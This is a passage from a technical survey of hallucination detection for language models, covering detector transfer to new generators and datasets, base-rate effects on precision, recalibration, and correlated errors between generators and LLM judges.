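Much of CHORD's advantage comes from simulating transfer to a new model during training. At each step, it sets aside one of the training models and favours updates that also improve detection on that model. Without this simulation, the average for the smallest Llama model fell from 0.794 to 0.714, barely above the 0.707 of the best method that needs no training. Training and testing used the same benchmarks, so the results show transfer to new models but don't establish transfer to new datasets.

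Other detectors avoid the problem by using information that has the same meaning in every model. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, describe GURI, which uses the ten most probable candidates for each token the generator writes. Earlier detectors of this kind used only the candidates' probabilities. GURI also uses their text, so it can distinguish uncertainty about the answer, as when "big" and "small" are both probable, from uncertainty about the wording, as when "big" and "huge" are.

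GURI splits the text of every candidate with one shared tokenizer and assigns each piece a fixed random code, so the word "small" has the same code whichever model proposed it. Goldshtein and colleagues trained GURI on the answers of one model and tested it on those of another, using three models and three datasets. In 17 of the 18 possible transfers, it beat LOS-Net, the best earlier detector based on probabilities alone, by an average of 11 to 14 AUROC points depending on the dataset. GURI also beat a simple confidence score in 17 of the 18 transfers, while LOS-Net did so in 7.

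A LOS-Net trained on labelled answers from the new generator is a harder baseline, and the transferred GURI beat it in only 5 of the 18 cases. In the other 13, training on those answers at least made up for LOS-Net being the weaker method.

*HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) reports gains in a narrower test, transfer from one language model to another. It studies attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens as it processes the current one. The method treats the strongest attention links in each layer as a network and records which loops appear and disappear from one layer to the next. A classifier then learns to predict hallucinations from the pattern of loops. Trained with Llama-3-8B and tested with Vicuna-7B, the classifier did 7% better than an existing attention score, and it did 3% better with the models swapped.

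The transfer test changed the model that supplied the attention data but used the same collection of human-labeled passages for both models. In describing the test, Samaga and colleagues do not mention using separate passages for training and testing. If the same passages were used for both, the classifier could have benefited from features of particular passages, such as their length. Vicuna is also a fine-tuned version of an earlier Llama model, so this transfer is easier than one between unrelated model families.

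### Moving a detector to a new dataset

Goldshtein and colleagues also tested GURI on datasets it was not trained on. HotpotQA and TriviaQA both ask factual questions with no supporting passage. When trained on one and tested on the other, with the same generator, GURI beat LOS-Net by an average of 3.8 points. The third dataset, a version of Natural Questions, includes a passage that contains the answer. In transfers to or from this dataset, average AUROC was 0.529 for GURI and 0.530 for LOS-Net. When trained and tested on the same dataset and generator, GURI averaged 0.791.

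One possible reason is that a passage changes the kind of error a generator makes. A generator working from memory may give several candidates similar probabilities when it lacks the answer. With a passage, it can copy the wrong phrase with high confidence, so a detector that relies on uncertainty would miss the error. Goldshtein and colleagues note that they cannot separate the effect of the passage from other differences between the datasets.

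When both the dataset and the generator changed, GURI did no better on average than the simple confidence score. That score is the mean, lowest or highest probability of the generator's words, whichever worked best on labelled answers from the new setting. A developer with a few labelled answers from that setting would have done about as well without a trained detector.

A detector can also fail on new data because the labelling rules differ. Goldshtein and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference text, so a refusal normally counted as a hallucination. Deng and colleagues counted "I don't know" as truthful. A detector that learned one rule perfectly would be wrong about almost every refusal under the other.

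### Why the transfer studies disagree

The table compares the AUROCs that studies report after transfer. The third column gives the score, if reported, when training and test data came from the same setting.

| Detector | What changed | AUROC, same setting | AUROC, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination neurons (Vaddi and Vaddi) | Subject and task | 0.783 | 0.563 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe (Tong and colleagues) | Subject | 0.657 | 0.612 |
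| Phrase removal (Tong and colleagues) | Subject | 0.794 | 0.931 |
| Raw activations (Deng and colleagues) | Generator | – | 0.47–0.52 |
| CHORD (Deng and colleagues) | Generator family | – | 0.79–0.83 |
| GURI (Goldshtein and colleagues) | Dataset, with or without a passage | 0.791 | 0.529 |

Most of the disagreement disappears when each kind of change is considered separately. Detectors do well when the task stays the same and their input has the same meaning in the new setting. GURI's candidate words and Tong and colleagues' shifts in preference keep their meaning with a new generator or a new subject, but raw activations don't keep theirs with a new generator. When the task changes, a detector can fail even with a well-designed input, as GURI did when only one of the two datasets included a passage.

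HalluZig beat one attention score and GURI beat LOS-Net, but neither result shows that the transferred detector was accurate. Methods that need no training are a harder baseline because they have no training data for the test data to differ from. In Deng and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy averaged between 0.69 and 0.72 on every generator, so there is little reason to train a detector that scores lower than this after transfer.

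### What a lower base rate does to a flag

A detector can transfer perfectly and still become much less useful if hallucinations are rarer in the new setting. HaluCheck's results on MedHallu, where half of the answers are hallucinated, are a good example. There, it had a recall, r, of about 0.689 and a false-positive rate, f, of about 0.126. If these two rates stay the same, precision at base rate b is

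precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f).

The table applies this to 1,000 answers.

| Base rate | Hallucinations caught | Hallucinations missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 344 | 156 | 63 | 0.845 |
| 20% | 138 | 62 | 101 | 0.58 |
| 5% | 34 | 16 | 120 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 7 | 3 | 125 | 0.05 |

When 5% of answers are hallucinated, almost four out of five flags are false alarms. When 1% are, 19 out of 20 flags are false alarms. The detector hasn't changed, but it has far more sound answers to flag by mistake.

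The same calculation is simpler with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an answer is hallucinated by r/f, which is about 5.5 for HaluCheck. At a base rate of 50%, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 5.5 to 1. At a base rate of 5%, they start at 1 to 19 and rise to about 1 to 3.5. To keep a precision of 0.845 at the 5% base rate with the same recall, HaluCheck would need a false-positive rate of about 0.7%, one nineteenth of its actual rate.

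Accuracy does not reveal the problem, because it rises from 0.78 to 0.86 as the base rate of hallucinations falls from 50% to 5%. HaluCheck is better at recognising sound answers than hallucinations, and at the lower base rate more of the answers are sound. The lower base rate does reduce the share of hallucinations among the answers HaluCheck passes, from about 26% to about 2%.

Recall and the false-positive rate are unlikely to stay the same in practice. Recall might be higher on ordinary medical errors, because MedHallu favours false answers that models mistake for true ones. But false alarms can become more common too. The version trained on MedHallu wrongly flagged half of HaluEval's sound answers. With that false-positive rate and a base rate of 5%, precision would be about 0.07.

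The base rate of wrong answers often differs widely, even between similar datasets. Llama-3.2-3B answered about 75% of HotpotQA's test questions and 40% of TriviaQA's incorrectly, according to Goldshtein and colleagues' labels. A study that reports only AUROC would not show how this difference affects a detector's precision.

### Why a threshold doesn't transfer

The best threshold for a detector's scores also depends on the base rate, the share of answers that are hallucinated. *HalluScan* tested this with six detection methods on four small open models' answers to questions from three datasets: commonsense questions (2.5% of answers hallucinated), Google search questions (74%), and questions about common misconceptions (93%). For each method, it took the threshold with the best F1 on one dataset and applied it to the others.

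The table gives F1 averaged over the six methods, with a calculated row for the all-positive baseline.

| Threshold chosen on | Commonsense (2.5%) | Search questions (74%) | Misconceptions (93%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Search questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Misconceptions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Flag everything | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

*HalluScan* concludes that class frequency dominates the results, and the last row supports this. Thresholds transferred between the two datasets with many hallucinations give F1 scores above 0.8, but these are lower than the baseline's. On the commonsense questions, the same thresholds do hardly better than flagging everything. They were probably so low that they flagged most answers, which gives a high F1 only where most answers are hallucinated.

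The scores are also odd when a threshold is tested on the dataset it was chosen for. A sufficiently low threshold flags every answer, so the best threshold for the misconceptions dataset should score at least 0.96 on the answers used to choose it, but the average was 0.85. The search may have excluded very low thresholds, or the experiment may have used different answers to choose the threshold and to test it. The commonsense results are also uncertain because that dataset had only five hallucinated answers out of 200.

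### Recalibrating on local data

Recalibration means adjusting a detector's scores or threshold to a new setting without retraining it. If only the base rate has changed, a formula is enough. Suppose a detector's score p is an accurate probability at the old base rate b. At the new base rate b′, the corrected probability p′ satisfies

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)].

At a base rate of 50%, a score of 0.9 means the odds that an answer is hallucinated are 9 to 1. At a base rate of 5%, the formula divides these odds by 19, giving 9 to 19, or a probability of 0.32. At that base rate, an answer with a score of 0.95 has an even chance of being hallucinated.

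The formula requires the new base rate, which a developer can try to estimate from the share of answers the detector flags. If that share is q, then q = br + (1 − b)f, so

b = (q − f) / (r − f).

If HaluCheck flagged 15.5% of a hospital's answers, the estimated base rate would be about 5%. But if the false-positive rate on those answers were 0.15 instead of 0.126, the estimate would fall to about 1%. A developer therefore needs some labeled answers from the hospital.

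Many scores aren't accurate probabilities to begin with. In *HalluScan*, answers to which the self-consistency method gave scores between 0.05 and 0.20 were hallucinated 39% to 69% of the time. Local labels can correct this too. A common method, Platt scaling, fits the curve

p = σ(as + c),

where s is the detector's score and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The constant c mostly absorbs a change in base rate, and a absorbs scores that are too extreme or too timid.

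A negative value of a would mean that sound answers tend to get higher scores, which can happen with a new generator. *HalluScan* reversed the scores of three of its six methods for this reason. One of them, which checks answers against retrieved evidence, had an AUROC of 0.454 over all answers after the reversal, worse than the 0.546 its original scores would have had.

Once the probabilities are accurate, the threshold depends on the costs of the two kinds of mistake. If a missed hallucination costs M and a false alarm costs A, flagging an answer is worthwhile when

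p > A / (A + M).

If a missed error in a medical leaflet is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary check, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05. A search engine that loses users whenever it withholds a good answer would need a much higher threshold.

The local sample has to include answers that the detector passed, because any hallucinations it missed are among them. The sample also has to be large when hallucinations are rare. At a base rate of 5%, a random sample of 200 answers contains about 10 hallucinations. If the detector catches 7 of 10, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Estimating HaluCheck's recall to within 10 percentage points would take about 80 hallucinations, or roughly 1,600 labelled answers.

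Recalibration can't repair a poor ranking, because moving the threshold or applying the Platt curve with a positive value of *a* keeps the answers in the same order and so leaves AUROC unchanged. Vaddi and Vaddi recommend calibrating neuron-based detectors separately for each domain, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.563 would still have that AUROC afterwards. Such a detector needs retraining on labelled examples from the new setting. For example, adding HaluEval examples to HaluCheck's medical training data raised its accuracy on HaluEval from 0.593 to 0.767, although that took thousands of labelled examples.

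## How often do a detector and a generator make the same mistake, and what reduces it?

A detector that is itself a language model may make the same mistakes as the generator it checks. Suppose a detector misses 50% of the false claims that it would have made itself and 20% of the others. If it would have made 40 out of 100 false claims, it misses 0.5 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 32 of them, compared with 20 if it would have made none. Testing it on errors from unrelated models, which it is less likely to share, would therefore overstate how well it checks a closely related model.

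Two models' errors are correlated if the models make mistakes on the same items more often than if their mistakes were independent. Most studies measure this indirectly, for example by counting how often two models give the same wrong answer. In this section, "hallucination" means a false statement, except in tests that supply a document, where it means content the document does not support.

### Agreement that accuracy alone produces

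Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%. A high rate of agreement is therefore poor evidence that they make the same mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA. If c is the observed rate of agreement and e is the rate expected from two independent models with the same accuracies, then

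CAPA = (c − e) / (1 − e).

For example, suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions. If they were independent, both would be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%. They would pick the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both are wrong, so their expected agreement is e = 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. If they agree on 76% of questions, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

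### How often do models share a wrong answer?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a question they both get wrong. It used results for 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard. On HELM, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

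Suppose a generator gets 100 of the HELM questions wrong, and a second model gets 70 of the same questions wrong. At the average rate, the second model gives the same wrong answer as the generator on 42 of them. If it were used as a detector and checked answers by comparing them with its own, it would pass those 42. If the models had picked their wrong answers at random, it would pass about 23.

Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone who half-knows the subject. Two people who studied separately would also share more than a third of their wrong answers. When the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error, which also raises the measured agreement.

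Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors. On HELM, their regression predicts 60% agreement for an average pair of models from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points on HELM, but about 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where having the same base architecture adds about 8.

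Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so they don't show whether the trend has continued in newer models.

### Common training data and strong associations

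The usual explanation for shared mistakes is that developers train their models on much of the same text. This is plausible, but testing it would require models that differ only in their training data. Two models' errors can also become dependent when one model helps train the other, as MiniCheck did for HaluCheck.

Common text can mislead models even if every sentence in it is true. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied spurious correlations, associations that often predict a fact without determining it. For example, a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace, but many people with such surnames were born elsewhere.

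Researchers invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer. A person's surname determined each attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small language models on half of the people and tested several detectors, including token probabilities and probes. Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but most failed at ρ = 0.9. A model that has never read about a person can still guess confidently from the surname, so its confidence no longer separates what it remembers from what it guesses.

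Wang and colleagues also trained models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. Stronger correlations made the models refuse less often, and increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help.

To test existing models, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured association as the number of Wikipedia articles that mention the entities in both the question and the model's answer, divided by the number that mention either. As this ratio rose, models including GPT-5 became more confident and repeated the same answer more often. They tested the detectors on two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. On the fifth of answers with the strongest association, most detectors did barely better than guessing.

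The ratio is only a rough measure, since two names can also appear together often because one is the correct answer to a question about the other. The study also tested each model's own signals and did not test whether a second model would accept the same false answer. A second model seems likely to accept it when the association comes from Wikipedia, which most models were probably trained on.

### Self-preference and shared ignorance

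A model judging its own false answer can accept it for two reasons. It may lack the fact that would expose the error, in which case it would accept the same claim from any source. It may also favour text that resembles its own output, a bias called self-preference, and so accept a claim that it would reject in other words. Another model with a different style might avoid self-preference, but it would help with the first problem only if it had the missing fact.

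A judge's high raw scores for its own answers don't establish bias, because the answers may be good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares these scores with trusted "gold" judgments of the same answers and counts only the excess as bias.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) distinguishes between benign and harmful cases of a judge preferring its own answer. The preference is benign when the judge's answer is better, and harmful when its answer is wrong and the alternative is correct. More accurate models showed more harmful preference when they were wrong. Reasoning at length before the verdict reduced harmful preference.

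This measure still mixes self-preference with lack of knowledge. A model that has just answered a question wrongly may favor its answer because it lacks the knowledge to detect the error. Researchers could separate the two by giving the judge two versions of the same false claim, one in its own words and one in another model's. A difference between its verdicts would be evidence of self-preference, while equal acceptance would suggest a lack of knowledge.

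Goel and colleagues tested whether judges also give higher marks to models that resemble them. They had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers, and measured similarity on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. More similar models received higher marks, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, even with the models' accuracy controlled for.

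In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%). If those accuracies also held for the free-text answers, the judge must have accepted at least 30 of every 59 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B (51%) and at least 16 of every 49 from Llama (33%). The real rates are probably higher, since the questions are harder without options to choose from.

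These rates are minimums, so the difference between the true rates could be larger or smaller. The experiment cannot show why the judge was lenient. Its similarity measure counts shared mistakes, so shared gaps in knowledge could explain much of the result even if the judge has no preference for a familiar style.

### Errors that a generator repeats every time

Repeated sampling can't expose an error that the generator makes in every sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are. They took a model's most likely answer and drew 15 more at random. If the answer was wrong and all 16 had the same meaning, they called it a self-consistent error.

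In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A larger model's errors are therefore more often ones it repeats. This may also be why more accurate judges defend their wrong answers more often.

Tan and colleagues then compared detectors on the two kinds of error. The table gives AUROC, averaged here over four generators and two question sets.

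| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probabilities | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Asking the generator whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe on the generator | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Probes on the generator and a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition, because a self-consistent error has zero entropy and so can never have higher entropy than a correct answer. The weaker results for the other methods are more informative because they don't follow from the definition.

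The last row shows the remedy from Tan and colleagues, who feed the generator's answer to a second model, train a separate probe on that model's activations, and take a weighted average of the two probes' scores. They reasoned that models rarely share self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

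That figure is very different from the 60% that Kim and colleagues found, but the two measure different things. Kim and colleagues gave the models a few fixed options per question and counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right, and counted an overlap only if that model consistently repeated the first model's error. A model might also accept a false answer that it would not have written.

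Adding a second model from a different family seems to help a little, and adding a larger one helps more. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, the generator's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model raised this to 0.836, and adding a Llama model of the same size raised it to 0.845. A probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.874 alone and 0.879 when combined with the generator's probe.

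### Which detectors can catch which errors?

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts hallucinations into four groups by whether the generator repeats them and whether it gives their words a high probability. The paper's name comes from these groups, and each cell below lists the detectors that should be able to catch that group.

| | Answer varies between samples | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift: repeated sampling, judge | Entrenched: independent judge only |
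| Low token probability | Confabulation: all three methods | Knotted: token probabilities, judge |

The entrenched group is the most dangerous if the judge is related to the generator, because only the judge could catch these errors and it may make the same ones. According to *The DECK Taxonomy*, a conference abstract of the same study, most teams use a judge alone.

Chauhan tested the scheme with three generators and four question sets. One prediction was that questions about popular people and things would produce entrenched errors, and most answers to those questions did fall into that category. But the count apparently includes correct answers, which are also usually confident and repeatable, so it is weak evidence about errors.

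The results also give only mixed support for choosing the most independent judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only judge from a company that made none of the three generators, was best in five of the twelve combinations of generator and question set. GPT-4o was best in six, including one where it judged its own answers. A judge's knowledge probably matters at least as much as its independence.

All the methods failed on questions with no known answer. The generators invented a confident answer to between 88% and 93% of them, and 13 of the 15 detectors Chauhan tried on GPT-4o had an AUROC below 0.5. The AUROC scores are imprecise because there were few acceptable responses to compare with, only 36 of 500 for Llama-3-8B. Chauhan recommends refusing such questions or running a search before scoring any answer, but a system would first need a way to recognise them.

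### Nine judges worth about two votes

Developers often combine several judges, hoping that one will catch what another misses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to checking a claim against a document. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

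Kohli recorded where each judge was wrong and calculated the correlation between every two records. This correlation, φ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two judges always err together. If k judges have an average correlation φ̄, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent votes divides the variance by k, but averaging correlated votes reduces it less. The formula gives the number of independent votes that would produce the same reduction. Nine judges with φ̄ = 0.391 provide 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Five judges with the same correlation provide 1.95, and adding more judges could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or 2.56.

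All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect this less than once. The judges gave a unanimous verdict on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, so unanimity does not prove that a verdict is correct.

A majority vote by a panel of judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two further sets of inference questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But identifying the best judge requires human labels, so a panel can still help a developer who would otherwise pick a weak judge.

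Mixing model families barely reduced the correlation, which averaged about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Step-by-step reasoning raised the panel's average correlation to 0.46, so a prompt that makes a single judge less biased may still make a panel less diverse. Kohli also tried cleverer ways of combining the votes, but the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

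Some of these shared "errors" may come from a shared convention for applying the labels. The prompt did not define them, and where all nine judges were wrong, half of their verdicts were "contradiction", a label that people gave to only 16.5% of the items. But the average correlation was 0.44 on a different task with fixed correct answers, so convention can't be the whole explanation. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. Comparing the judges with this panel favours people, because their own majority defines the correct answer.

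Panels can do better on other tasks. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law examinations, cites an earlier study in which pooling three models raised agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model, on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. The judges had the full grading context and gave marks on a scale, so averaging could cancel out individual strictness or leniency. Pooling yes-or-no votes offers less of this benefit.

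### Giving the judge the evidence

Retrieved evidence can help a detector catch a generator's mistake when both lack the same knowledge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The generator answered that the passages it had retrieved did not include the cost. A judge that saw only the answer found no error in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it found a passage that gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

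Researchers at the company Hosho tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact, with prices that differed by a factor of 10 to 17. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Part of this gain comes from the test's design, because its labels record whether the source supports a claim, which a judge can only guess without seeing the source.

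The judge needs the right source, but rarely all of it. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, giving the judge only the most relevant 11% of the text preserved 98% of its recall. Hiding the true source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the true source with a plausible but wrong document was much worse, and raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

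Giving judges evidence also doesn't make their errors independent. Kohli's nine judges were always given both sentences, and their errors were still strongly correlated. They could misread the same sentence in the same way without having to recall anything. If a generator and a judge both rely on the same false document, supplying it makes them more likely to agree on the same mistake.

### Giving the judge a trusted answer

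A reference answer helps more when a question has one correct answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with answers, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and people graded the 1,200 responses. Five of these models then served as judges.

Judges agreed with people mainly on questions that the judges could answer themselves. In one test, GPT-4o had to pick the correct response from two, using its own answer as the reference. Its agreement with people (kappa) was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. A reference written by the judge can only reinforce a mistake that the judge shares with the generator.

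The next table shows how different references affected the judges on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The last two columns separate the questions by whether the judge itself had answered them correctly.

| Reference | Kappa, all | Judge was right | Judge was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
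| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

An expert's reference answer raised agreement from 0.22 to 0.57 on the questions the judge had got wrong. A model's answer was nearly as useful once people had confirmed it, and confirming answers is probably cheaper than having experts write them all. The confirmation matters because Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15 of the 40 reference answers they examined that GPT-4 had written for the existing benchmark.

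Even when given the expert's answer, judges did worse on questions they could not answer themselves, though those questions may also be harder to grade. A judge with a correct reference must still decide whether a partial answer is good enough. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), judges given the correct answer matched a person's grade of "correct", "incomplete" or "incorrect" on only 50% to 69% of 330 responses, depending on the model and the prompt.

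Kumar and colleagues found that references helped with single-answer questions but not with news summaries, which can be good in many different ways. Giving a judge a correct reference summary along with the article erased 82% of the precision it had gained from the article. References are also slow to produce, and each of the financial questions took about an hour to write and verify. When a system answers new questions from users, there is no trusted answer to compare with.

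### When judges agree well with people

Several studies find that judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. For *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, experts graded 925 responses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched their consensus 89.4% of the time, and they matched each other 90.9% of the time. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional reasoning, two of three judges had a kappa of about 0.60 with experts, and the kappa between experts was 0.59.

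The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions, also rarely made the most important error for a detector to avoid, which is passing a wrong answer. It agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers, and most of the disagreements were correct answers that it rejected. People considered 28.0% of the answers wrong, and the judge wrongly passed only 0.9% of all answers, so it missed about 3% of the wrong ones.

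Other results are less favourable. On Brazilian university entrance questions, *BLUEX v2* (2026) reports kappas of 0.64 and 0.69 between a judge and two reviewers, compared with 0.82 between the reviewers, and the judge tended to be too lenient. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of a chatbot for students, used GPT-5.4 as the judge and gave it the retrieved text. The judge's kappa with people was 0.40 for groundedness and 0.14 for correctness. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compared judges with people on 20 datasets, found that agreement varied widely, and recommends checking a judge against people on each task before using it.

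Some of this variation comes from the type of task. Judges in *PRBench* decided whether a response met a specific, expert-written criterion, which takes less knowledge than deciding whether a free-form answer is true.

High agreement can also hide correlated errors when few answers are false, because most of the agreement then comes from correct answers. Measuring the detector's miss rate on false answers separately for each generator would reveal these errors.

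### Correcting a judge with human labels

A sample of answers labelled by people can correct a judge's estimate of how often a generator is right. Suppose a judge passes 90% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 500 more, it passes 89%, but people find that only 81% are correct. The judge overestimates accuracy by 8 percentage points on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 82%. This works even if the judge shares the generator's mistakes, as long as the people labelling the sample don't share them.

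Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, calculated how much human work such a correction can save. Let ρ now be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Adding the judge's verdicts is worth at most as much as multiplying the number of human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²).

They proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the truth at least 50% of the time but no more often than the generator answers correctly. The factor is then at most 2, so a developer who would need 1,000 human labels without a judge still needs at least 500, however many verdicts the judge provides. The saving was usually smaller in their experiments.

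The limit is hard to avoid when hallucinations are rare. If a generator is right 95% of the time, the limit applies unless the judge is right more than 95% of the time.

Dorner and colleagues also showed why it is risky to compare generators with an uncorrected judge. A judge with 90% agreement can overstate or understate a generator's accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, and the bias can differ between generators. So in the worst case, the judge can reverse the order of two generators whose true accuracies differ by almost 20 points. When they used Llama-3-70B, which was 79% accurate, to rank ten leading models, the order changed substantially.

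The correction fixes only the estimate of the overall error rate. In the example, the developer learns that about 18% of the answers are wrong rather than 10%, but the judge still passes the same false answers.
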